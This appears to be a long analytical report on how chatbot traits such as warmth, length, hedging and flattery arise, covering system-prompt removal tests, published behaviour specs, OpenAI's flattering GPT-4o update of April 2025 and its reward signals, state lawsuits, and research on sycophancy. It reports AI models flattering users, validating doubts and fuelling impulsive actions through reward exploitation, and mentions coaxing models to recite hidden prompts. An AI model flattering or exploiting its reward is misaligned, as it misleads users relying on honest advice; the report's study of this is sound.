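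Counter-instructions can also create new habits. Breunig blames Fable 5's cramped prose partly on a prompt that discouraged bullet points without saying why, which led the model to pack short, list-like points into dense paragraphs. *FIGS* found that its accuracy prompt reduced flattery but made the models worse at giving encouragement that users had earned, and more than half of the new failures were severe. If a chatbot is cold about a good business plan, the cause may be an instruction meant to stop it from praising bad ones.

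### The Codex instruction

OpenAI has given outsiders an unusually clean way to run the removal test. Its recent models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures frequently in their metaphors. When employees noticed this while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the company added an instruction against it to the Codex prompt. It later published a command that starts Codex without that instruction.

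The command finds the stored instructions for GPT-5.5 on the user's computer, deletes every line that contains the word "goblins", saves the rest to a temporary file, and launches Codex with that file as its prompt. The model and the remaining lines stay the same, so a tester can give Codex the same tasks with and without the deleted lines and count the creature words. It helps to compare the two files first, because deleting whole lines also removes anything else written on them.

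If the model mentions creatures much more often without the instruction, the prompt was restraining a habit learned in training. An outsider could not have found what in training caused the habit, but OpenAI traced it to a reward for playful style, using training records and reward scores that only it had.

The same method would work for warmth or length if other companies published their prompts in a form users could edit. For instance, a tester could delete the line asking for brief answers and measure how much longer the replies became.

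### Incomplete prompts and mixed causes

Outsiders often have only part of the prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, while other chats use unpublished versions. Willison found that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending a conversation that weren't in the published text. When he asked about them, the model replied that separate blocks on memory, search and other features follow the core prompt.

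That answer may be right, but a model can invent a plausible prompt as easily as a plausible fact. Leaked prompts carry the same risk, since people often get them by persuading the model to recite its instructions. One check is to extract the text several times in separate conversations, because an invented prompt will probably change between attempts. Another is to compare the leak with whatever the company has published. Breunig worked from a leaked copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt, and its rules on lists match Anthropic's published version word for word. His copy also has rules on which financial details are too sensitive to store. If these belong to the unpublished memory block, outsiders can't check them against a published text.

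Even with an authentic system prompt, a reader who doesn't test it can misidentify the cause of a behavior. In April 2025 Willison first blamed GPT-4o's flattery on a line about matching the user's "vibe", but OpenAI later said the line wasn't the cause.

Prompts also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published two versions of the Opus 5 prompt, on 30 October and 9 November 2026, and the Grok change took effect in the middle of the night. Testers should therefore record when they collected each reply and which prompt was in force. Willison's public archive of Claude prompts helps, because a program checks for changes daily.

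A prompt and training can also act together, so it is misleading to name only one as the cause. Suppose a line asking for encouragement multiplies the odds of agreeing with the baker by four. A model that would otherwise agree 2% of the time then agrees about 8% of the time, while one that would otherwise agree 30% of the time agrees 63% of the time. The line adds 6 points in the first chatbot and 33 in the second. The removal test correctly shows that the line matters in the second chatbot, but its effect is this large only because the model was already inclined to agree.

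Finally, a model can keep a habit it learned under a prompt after the prompt is gone. OpenAI rewarded a playful style only under the Nerdy prompt, yet creature words also spread to replies without that prompt. So a removal test can rule out a chatbot's current prompt as the cause of a habit without ruling out the prompts its developer used in training.

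## What do published behaviour documents show about what developers wanted?

Some developers also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave in general, whatever the system prompt. OpenAI has kept a public Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic has its constitution. Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. These documents provide evidence of whether a developer wanted a trait, but hardly any evidence of where the trait entered. OpenAI describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and tries to keep training recipes out of it.

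The relevant version of a behaviour document is the one in force when the model came out. OpenAI's versions include those of 12 February, 11 April and 27 October 2025, and 18 August and 29 October 2026. Judging a chatbot from the summer of 2026 by the October 2026 text applies a standard that OpenAI had not yet published. Even the right version may be slightly ahead of the model, because OpenAI usually aims the Spec at behaviour up to three months in the future.

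### The four traits

By February 2025, OpenAI wanted its models to be warm without flattering users. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". That version of the spec also said the model should not be "a sponge that doles out praise", which The Decoder read as a response to criticism of overly agreeable chatbots.

Both ideas remained in October 2025, when OpenAI's rules covered all four traits. Each rule has a level of authority. A user-level default holds until a user or developer explicitly asks for something else, but hints such as the user's tone or past conversations can override a guideline.

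| Trait | Main rule | Level | What OpenAI wanted | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "Be warm" | Guideline | Kindness, and humour that fits the context | Saccharine replies and "therapy speak" |
| Length | "Be thorough but efficient" | Guideline | Detailed, educational replies | Redundant or uninformative text |
| Hedging | "Express uncertainty" | Guideline | Doubt stated wherever it should affect what the user does | Stock hedges and disclaimers, under the rule on length |
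| Agreement | "Don't be sycophantic" | User | Constructive criticism of users' work | Flattery, and changing a stance solely to agree |

The bread reply clearly breaches these rules in three ways. The baker asked for an opinion on her plan, and OpenAI wanted constructive feedback in such cases, so the model should have plainly pointed out the missing postage. It should not have given in when she insisted that customers would pay extra. Its remark that costs can vary also resembles "there's no one-size-fits-all solution", a phrase that OpenAI lists as excessive hedging.

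The reply's warmth and length are harder to judge. OpenAI wanted friendliness, and another default, on conversational sense, calls for longer answers when someone needs step-by-step advice and shorter ones when someone is brainstorming. The baker could have been looking for advice or brainstorming.

OpenAI's ban on sycophancy makes it less likely that the company deliberately chose the flattery, while its "Be warm" guideline makes it more likely that it chose the friendliness. The rule on length supports neither explanation, because it gives reasons for both longer and shorter replies.

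### How much of a trait the developer wanted

OpenAI illustrates its rules with pairs of approved and rejected replies, and says the approved ones also demonstrate the style it wants. In one pair, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about fast food in a hotel room. The poem has eight words and doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The approved reply, about 160 words long, opens with a paragraph of praise, suggests adding a sensory detail, mentions that the poem doesn't follow the pattern but says this is perfectly fine, and closes by calling the poem unique and evocative. The rejected reply is about 50 words long and fails because it never mentions the pattern.

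A tester who measured flattery by counting compliments, or wordiness by counting words, would mark the approved reply as the worse one. So at least for a harmless poem, OpenAI was content with a good deal of praise as long as the reply included the criticism too. The bread reply also has a lot of praise and one small reservation, but the missing postage costs the baker £4 a loaf, while the haiku's fault didn't matter.

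In another pair, the user quotes a definition of the electoral college and says it seems "kind of bad". OpenAI rejects as sycophantic a reply that contradicts the user and calls the definition great. The company evidently counts empty praise as sycophancy even when it goes against the user's opinion, and a test that measures only agreement would not detect such praise.

The examples also set rough limits on warmth. When a user dreads Monday, OpenAI approves a reply that suggests planning a good coffee and rejects one that says "You've totally got this" with an emoji, as hyperbole. When a user excitedly announces a law school place, it approves an equally excited reply and rejects one that congratulates the user and then asks whether they feel ready for the work, because this plays down their joy.

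If the baker had only announced her bread business, without asking for an opinion, the law school example would favour celebrating with her. A separate guideline tells the model to point out briefly when a plan may conflict with the user's long-term goals, which would favour mentioning postage. OpenAI leaves the model to judge how to balance the two, so a warm reply that made the postage easy to miss could be a fair attempt to follow the Spec or a sign of a skewed reward.

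For hedging, simple arithmetic shows how much the Spec leaves open. OpenAI ranks five outcomes, from best to worst:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

OpenAI ranks the outcomes but doesn't say how much better each is than the next. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 10 points, a hedged right answer 8 and a hedged wrong answer 0, and the model is 70% sure of its answer. If a confident wrong answer loses 10 points, answering confidently earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average and hedging earns 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so the model should hedge. If a confident wrong answer loses only 2 points, answering confidently earns 6.4, so the model shouldn't hedge. With the larger penalty, the model should prefer hedging until it is 83% sure, and with the smaller one until it is 50% sure. Both penalties fit OpenAI's order, so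 a model that hedges constantly and one that rarely does could each be what the company wanted. OpenAI adds that higher stakes call for more explicit doubt, which amounts to a larger penalty for confident errors, but it gives no figures for this either.

A behaviour document can therefore show that a developer wanted some of a trait, but not whether it wanted the amount seen in its chatbot, unless that amount is extreme enough to break one of the document's limits.

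### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

The bigger change for this report is that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style guidance and left style to users' preferences. According to Infobae, the company's reason is that preferences vary with language, culture and the individual, and that users' feedback and context are the evidence of what they prefer.

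In the October 2025 version, the main rules on warmth and length were in the style section, and those on uncertainty and sycophancy were in the honesty section. Warmth and length therefore probably lost the most text. The default on agreement is still firm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one merely because it thinks they would like to hear it. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, users who have called themselves committed Democrats and ask about a Supreme Court decision should get both sides' arguments unless they have explicitly requested a partisan view.

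Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. But he objects that OpenAI treated "love humanity" and "be curious" as style when it cut them back, since loving humanity is not a matter of style. His objection is relevant to warmth, which could count either as a style that OpenAI has handed over to users or as part of "care", one of the five values. Which reading is chosen affects whether a cold reply from a later model breaches the Spec.

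The revision leaves testers with less text to check later models against. Under the 2025 version, a tester could fault a six-hundred-word answer by citing the rule against redundant text. Under the new version, the tester would first have to show that the user preferred a shorter answer. A long reply to the baker is a breach if she has asked for short answers in her settings, but testers have much less basis for faulting it if she has expressed no preference.

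The revision also makes it harder to distinguish reward exploitation from what the designers wanted. If the designers want whatever style each user prefers and treat feedback as evidence of preference, then long replies that users upvote are close to what the designers wanted. Upvotes could still mislead if users reward a long answer for looking thorough and never read past the second paragraph. But outsiders can no longer judge length against a published standard that is independent of the ratings. Flattery is different, because OpenAI still doesn't want the model to guess what perspective people would like and then adopt it.

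On the day of the revision, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users a model with shorter answers, so it evidently still had preferences about style, including length. A rule can disappear from the Spec for several reasons, just as a counter-instruction can disappear from a system prompt. For example, OpenAI says it once advised its models to show their work before answering hard calculations, and later models learned to do so through reinforcement learning.

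Anthropic's constitution is even harder to use as a checklist. The broadcaster CNA describes it as a set of written principles that guide the model's behaviour and make its values more transparent. Mowshowitz says it emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI writes rules of action, and he thinks the contrast may have widened with the October revision. Honesty would rule out telling the baker that a loss-making plan is inspired, but it doesn't determine how long the reply should be. Anthropic's published system prompts are more specific about the tone and length of Claude's replies.

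### Whether the documents mean what they say

A company can publish a rule that it does not intend to follow. OpenAI has an obvious motive to look good, and the 2025 versions of its Model Spec list protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its three goals. A public ban on sycophancy also became more useful to OpenAI once plaintiffs began to allege that ChatGPT was sycophantic by design.

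A published ban on flattery is stronger evidence that a company didn't want a flattering chatbot if the company actually uses the document. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a company wanted flattery. If the document is only for show, a company that wanted flattery might still publish a ban 70% of the time, compared with 95% for a company that didn't. The ban would then lower the investigator's estimate only to 42%. If the company trains and tests its models on the document, a ban would make it harder for a company that wanted flattery to get it, so the 70% might fall to 10%. The estimate would then drop to about 10%.

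OpenAI appears to use the Spec. The company says that it trains models to follow it, that dozens of employees have written parts of it, and that teams from research to legal use it to discuss how models should behave. These are OpenAI's own claims, but the Spec's content supports them, because it covers details that a document written only for publicity probably would not. For example, under the 2025 version, a model asked for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a string of characters it is unlikely to have memorised, should admit that it isn't sure and suggest a proper tool.

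OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. That would be risky to publish if internal messages showed the opposite, particularly now that state attorneys general accuse the company of building dependency. I would not give this much weight on its own, since companies sometimes publish promises that their own records contradict.

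A developer can also write a rule after the fact. OpenAI says that when training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, it adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. Suppose training makes replies longer without anyone planning it, testers come to like the detail, and OpenAI adds a rule favouring thoroughness to the next version of the Spec. A reader who saw the long replies and the rule together would conclude that OpenAI had chosen the length from the start. An endorsement is therefore stronger evidence of intent if it predates a model's training than if it appears at release or later.

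Breaches are ambiguous too. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec:

- Training lags behind a revision.
- Training inadvertently teaches the wrong behaviour.
- Training can't cover every situation.
- A model gives the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behaves differently elsewhere.

Reward exploitation belongs mainly under the second reason, but so does flattery copied from example answers. An outsider who sees only the breach can't tell which reason applies. For example, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 while its ban on sycophancy was in force, and the ban alone doesn't explain why the update broke it. OpenAI's warning that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec doesn't help much, because the company used the same words in October 2025 and October 2026.

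### Testing models against the documents

In early 2025 OpenAI was testing how closely its models followed these rules, using routine and complex prompts that AI had generated and experts had reviewed. It also ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. Early results showed improvement, though OpenAI acknowledged that more work remained.

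In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI charted successive models' compliance with each section of the Spec and concluded that alignment had improved broadly. It attributed a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules.

With few examples, the result for any one rule is imprecise. If a model passes nine of ten sycophancy scenarios, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. A pass rate also doesn't show the direction of the failures, because a model can fail a warmth scenario by being curt or by gushing.

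The rule on sycophancy is the easiest to test independently, because it doesn't depend on how much of a trait OpenAI wanted. Under the October 2025 text, the factual parts of an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question. A tester can submit the bread plan many times, sometimes as the user's own idea and sometimes as a stranger's, and count how often the reply points out that postage would cost about £4 a loaf. If the model mentions this in 90% of replies about the stranger's plan but 40% of replies about the user's own, it has broken the rule, however warm or long the replies are.

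## Was the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 an accident or a decision?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then explained how it had trained, tested and approved the update. New York Times reporters later interviewed people who worked there, and in 2026 the episode appeared in lawsuits accusing the company of making ChatGPT agreeable on purpose. Few other cases offer as much evidence about what a developer did at each stage.

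GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI says it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness after the launch in May 2024. For each update, its engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them. OpenAI began rolling out the April update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

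OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal. ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

### What happened in training

The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. The change OpenAI describes most fully is a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of what it calls its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably pushed the model further towards agreement, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

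According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose half of the total reward comes from the primary signal, which scores a flattering reply 2 points below a blunt one, and half from other signals, which score it 1 point above. Overall, a flattering reply earns 0.5 points less than a blunt one. The engineers then give the thumbs data a tenth of the weight and shrink the other two shares to 45% each. If the thumbs data score flattery 3 points higher than bluntness, the gap falls to 0.15 points (0.45 × −2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = −0.15). Suppose another change in the update also shifts the reward 0.35 points towards flattery. The table applies the training formula from earlier, with β at 2, to a model that flatters in 30% of its replies before reinforcement learning.

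| Version of the update | Reward advantage of flattery | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | −0.50 | 14% |
| Thumbs signal only | −0.15 | 24% |
| Other change only | −0.15 | 24% |
| Both changes | +0.20 | 39% |

Either change alone raises the rate of flattery after training from 14% to 24%, which is still below the 30% before training. With both changes, training increases flattery. A test for flattery would have caught the problem early, because it would have detected the effect of either change alone. A test of general quality could easily miss that effect, or even show an improvement.

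OpenAI published its explanation on 2 May, a week after the rollout, and called it an early assessment. It did not describe retraining the update without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the same cause, saying that several OpenAI teams reviewed the update's ingredients and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Both accounts come from OpenAI's staff, so their agreement adds less than it might seem to.

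OpenAI says the version it restored in the rollback was more balanced, so the difference must come from something that changed between the two versions. But the changes all went out together and the rollback removed all of them, so we can't tell from it which one mattered most.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on the finished model. Fixed evaluations covered maths, coding, chat and personality. Experienced model designers talked to the model to see whether it felt right, which the company calls a vibe check. Safety tests, which focused mostly on malicious users, could block a launch. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test and looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

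None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test was also weak because it compared thumbs ratings, among other things, and the new reward signal was based on thumbs ratings too. If users overrate flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and a test that includes the same kind of ratings then favours the more flattering model. A model trained to earn good ratings would therefore be expected to get them, whether or not it had become more useful. The designers who talked to the model were better placed to notice the problem.

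### The decision to release

OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off", and that some were concerned about the change in its tone and style. The company had to weigh these few testers' concerns against good results in its evaluations and A/B tests. It chose to release the model, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a fuller account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes and narrowed them to the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. One version, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

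Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. According to one member, the team said that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going and used over-the-top language to validate users. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite the team's concerns.

This doesn't quite fit with OpenAI's statement in May that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the team had a channel about sycophancy, some testers had already identified the problem. Both accounts could be true if the channel was separate from the formal test, or if nobody passed its contents on to the people who approved the release. OpenAI also concedes that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel but don't quote from it.

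Some retellings make the warning stronger than it was in the Times. The Decoder writes that the team warned against the release, but the team member in the Times account said only that HH felt off.

Some of HH's flattery may also have come from the selection effect mentioned earlier, in which a company ships whichever version users like best. Suppose that engineers have five candidates that are equally good at maths and coding, but chance differences in their recipes lead them to flatter in 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35% of replies. If people return slightly more often to a chatbot that flatters them, a large enough A/B test will favour the candidate at 35%. The more candidates there are, the more likely one is to be extreme. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reporters say how flattering the other finalists were.

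### The version OpenAI brought back

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. But GG was also better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains, so it made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

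The return to GG is the clearest example of a tolerated side effect in the episode. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI asked for GG's flattery, but the chief executive knew about it, and the company restored the model for its other qualities. That same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the restored version as more balanced, which it presumably was compared with HH. OpenAI was testing fixes at the time, so it may have intended to tolerate the flattery only temporarily.

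### An unintended result

OpenAI says the flattery was an unintended result of focusing too much on short-term feedback while trying to make the default personality more intuitive and effective. It adds that desirable qualities, such as trying to be supportive, can have unintended side effects. On the day of the release, Altman presented the update as an improvement in both intelligence and personality, so some change in personality was deliberate. OpenAI denies only that it meant the result to be "overly supportive but disingenuous".

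There are good reasons to believe OpenAI's explanation. The company's published rules prohibited sycophancy, and the explanation doesn't require anyone to have wanted it. OpenAI also admits that it had no launch test for sycophancy and that it released the model despite its own experts' doubts. A company making up a convenient story would probably have left out these embarrassing details, and plaintiffs now use OpenAI's statements against it.

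The speed of the withdrawal is weaker evidence of an accident than it looks. Users began complaining straight away, and a company that had wanted the flattery would have been just as embarrassed and might have withdrawn it just as quickly.

### The case that it served engagement

Critics can call the flattery a decision even if no one at OpenAI wanted it, because the company chose the process that produced it. On this view, if a company rewards what users like, releases the version they return to most, has no test for flattery and overrides the staff who notice it, its chatbot will sooner or later flatter people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI. The company was also under pressure to attract more users and paying customers to justify its valuation. Gretchen Krueger,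 who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks and that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told the reporters that the company wants to help users reach their goals, and that it pays attention to whether they return because this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits are reasonable to measure, but they don't show whether people came back for good advice or for praise.

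Several plaintiffs go further and allege that the agreeableness was intentional. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* reports that Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, accuses the company of concealing features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic". She argues that the design draws people in to maximise their time on ChatGPT, and says OpenAI wanted to keep young users engaged so it could collect their personal data for commercial benefit. A press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) accuses the company of embedding "a trained tendency toward agreement".

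Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted the day after the filings that no court had established these allegations. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that no system is perfect. He said the company had introduced age-specific protections and would keep working with experts on safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders. In the statement quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, OpenAI also offered to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Neither reply addresses the claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable.

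The states accuse OpenAI of different things. Mayes describes a deliberate design, while Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, writes of a company "recklessly introducing unsafe ChatGPT models", which is closer to tolerance. Texas sued separately, and FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that the state's complaint describes an undertrained product released without adequate guardrails, which suggests carelessness more than design. A document showing that OpenAI hadn't understood what it was releasing would support Texas but weaken Arizona's claim that the design was deliberate.

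The courts may never need to decide why ChatGPT flattered its users. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the eight states claim that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable people to serious risks. A judge could find that the marketing misled people without deciding the reason for the flattery.

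Plaintiffs also treat OpenAI's own statement as an admission. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximise engagement, and cites the company's statement that the model "skewed" towards overly supportive replies. Florida, which in June 2026 became the first state to sue, relies on the same statement, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. But in the original, that sentence begins with "As a result", and the one before it blames too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI was admitting an outcome and a cause, and the sentence gives no reason to think it had planned the outcome.

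### What if users really prefer flattery?

OpenAI treats thumbs ratings as a faulty proxy for good replies in its explanation, which assumes that the replies people like can differ from good ones. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, tested what people like and how it affects them.

They first compared how 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and human advisers responded to people describing their own actions. On average, the models endorsed those actions 49% more often than the humans did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

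The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to do one or the other. People who got the affirming replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute, 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

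Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. One experiment also made some replies warm and humanlike and others neutral, but the tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer could therefore remove ChatGPT's warmth and leave the harmful part of its sycophancy in place.

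On this evidence, OpenAI's ratings probably weren't noisy or careless. People like being told that they are right, and thumbs ratings record what people like, so collecting more or cleaner ratings wouldn't change that. OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, but it could run into the same problem if it measured satisfaction by whether people come back, because the participants who got affirmation also wanted to return.

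Ratings are therefore a poor measure of good advice, though they probably predict return visits fairly well. As in the earlier example of the morale-boosting companion, whether GPT-4o exploited its reward depends on which of the two its designers wanted. The experiments don't show which, but they do suggest that a company could end up with flattery without choosing it, and that a company that trains on user ratings today can hardly claim to be surprised. OpenAI had some warning even in 2025, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021.

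The study does not explain why so many users hated HH. One possible reason is that people mostly reward flattery they don't recognise. Stanford (2026), the university's account of the research, reports that the models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to be unemployed to a girlfriend for two years, and a model answered that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. HH was much less subtle. The people who complained were also OpenAI's most vocal users, whose tastes may differ from those of the average person in an A/B test. If people do mostly reward flattery they don't recognise, public outcry will remove crude flattery and leave the milder kind, which is roughly what happened when OpenAI went back to GG.

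Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but didn't observe whether they did. They compared affirming replies with disapproving ones but not with neutral ones, and recruited only people in the United States. The four OpenAI employees' account of HH describes what users actually did but includes no figures.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on user preferences, but says questions remain about the study's methods. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser, an editor or an assistant. The choice of baseline affects the 49% figure, which depends on how often humans agree. It matters less for the finding that people prefer affirmation,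 which comes from comparing two kinds of reply.

### Causing it and tolerating it

The flattery could have been both an accident and a decision, at different stages. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the people who set the weights of the reward signals caused it, while the people who approved the release let it through. They may have been different people, and they may have known different things.

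For the training stage, reward exploitation best describes what we know. OpenAI says that its primary signal had been restraining sycophancy, and the Times reporters don't describe anyone setting out to increase it. HH's flattery was also so crude that even a company interested only in return visits would probably have wanted something subtler. This conclusion relies heavily on OpenAI's own account of its reward signals, and the engagement reading would be much stronger if that account were wrong.

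OpenAI knowingly took a risk by releasing a model that some of its own experts had doubts about. Whether it knowingly accepted flattery in particular depends on what the people who approved the release had heard. If they knew only that the tone seemed off, they failed to look into a vague warning, but if they knew about the Slack discussions, they accepted a known fault in exchange for better metrics. The Times account makes the second more likely, though it doesn't establish what they had read. There is much less doubt about GG, because Altman had publicly acknowledged the problem.

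The two stages also need different fixes. Reducing the weight of the thumbs signal would address the cause, but it would not stop the company from releasing another flattering model. OpenAI promised changes to both stages. It said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

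OpenAI's internal records could settle most of what is left.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The update trained again without the thumbs signal | Whether that signal caused the flattery, or only added to the effect of other changes |
| A/B results for every finalist, including daily return rates | How much HH gained, and whether the test favoured the most flattering candidate |
| The proposal for the thumbs signal and any debate about its weight | Whether its designers wanted better answers or more return visits |
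| Dated messages from the Slack channel | What the testers had recognised before 24 April, and who had read it |
| Notes from the release decision | What the people who approved HH knew, and which results persuaded them |
| Discussions about going back to GG | Whether anyone proposed an older, less flattering version, and why OpenAI rejected it |

The proposal for the thumbs signal would probably be the best evidence of intent. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is a sensible reason to train on such ratings. If that was the reason for the proposal, the flattery looks like an accident of training. If the people who proposed the signal expected it to increase daily use and noticed that flattery would help, the flattery was much closer to a deliberate product choice. The proposal might well mention both quality and use, since many people at a company will believe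 that a better product brings users back. In that case, the useful evidence would be what the team did when the two goals conflicted. The release of HH is the only such conflict for which we have a detailed account.

The lawsuits may reveal some of these records, because American courts can order companies to hand over relevant documents before a trial. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, because HH was public for only a few days and, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026), OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

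## What do changes of course between versions show?

Withdrawing GPT-4o was one of many changes OpenAI has made to how ChatGPT talks to people. The company made GPT-5 warmer after users called it cold, cut caveats from replies in March 2026, and announced shorter, less flattering answers for free users that October. Each change gives outsiders two versions to compare and some indication of what the company thought of the earlier one.

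A developer that withdraws a version no longer wants it in use. It is harder to tell whether the developer wanted the version's behaviour before then, since a company may drop something it liked because of complaints, costs or legal risk. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a company wanted its chatbot to flatter people. After a public outcry, the company might withdraw the flattering version 80% of the time if it never wanted the flattery, and 60% of the time if it did. A withdrawal would then lower the probability that it wanted the flattery only from 50% to 43%. If nobody outside has complained, the figures might be 30% and 2%, because a company that likes its chatbot's manner has little reason to change it. A withdrawal would then lower the probability from 50% to 6%.

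### Withdrawals for other reasons

Even an unprompted withdrawal can mislead people about a particular trait. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a dated log of model changes, the company rolled back a version of its reasoning model o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it. OpenAI meant the new version to improve the length of replies, but went back to the old one because its monitoring tools had detected more content flags, which presumably mark text that may break its rules. Someone who measured only length would have seen it change and change back, and might have concluded that OpenAI disliked the new length.

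Retirements are even weaker evidence. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 doesn't show that the company rejected the model's flattery, because it also retired GPT-5, which it had promoted as less sycophantic, at the same time. It also plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol on 23 December 2026. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to free up computing power for newer models, and that users protested, one calling GPT-5.6 "the last great writing model". Nothing here suggests that OpenAI disliked how GPT-5.6 writes.

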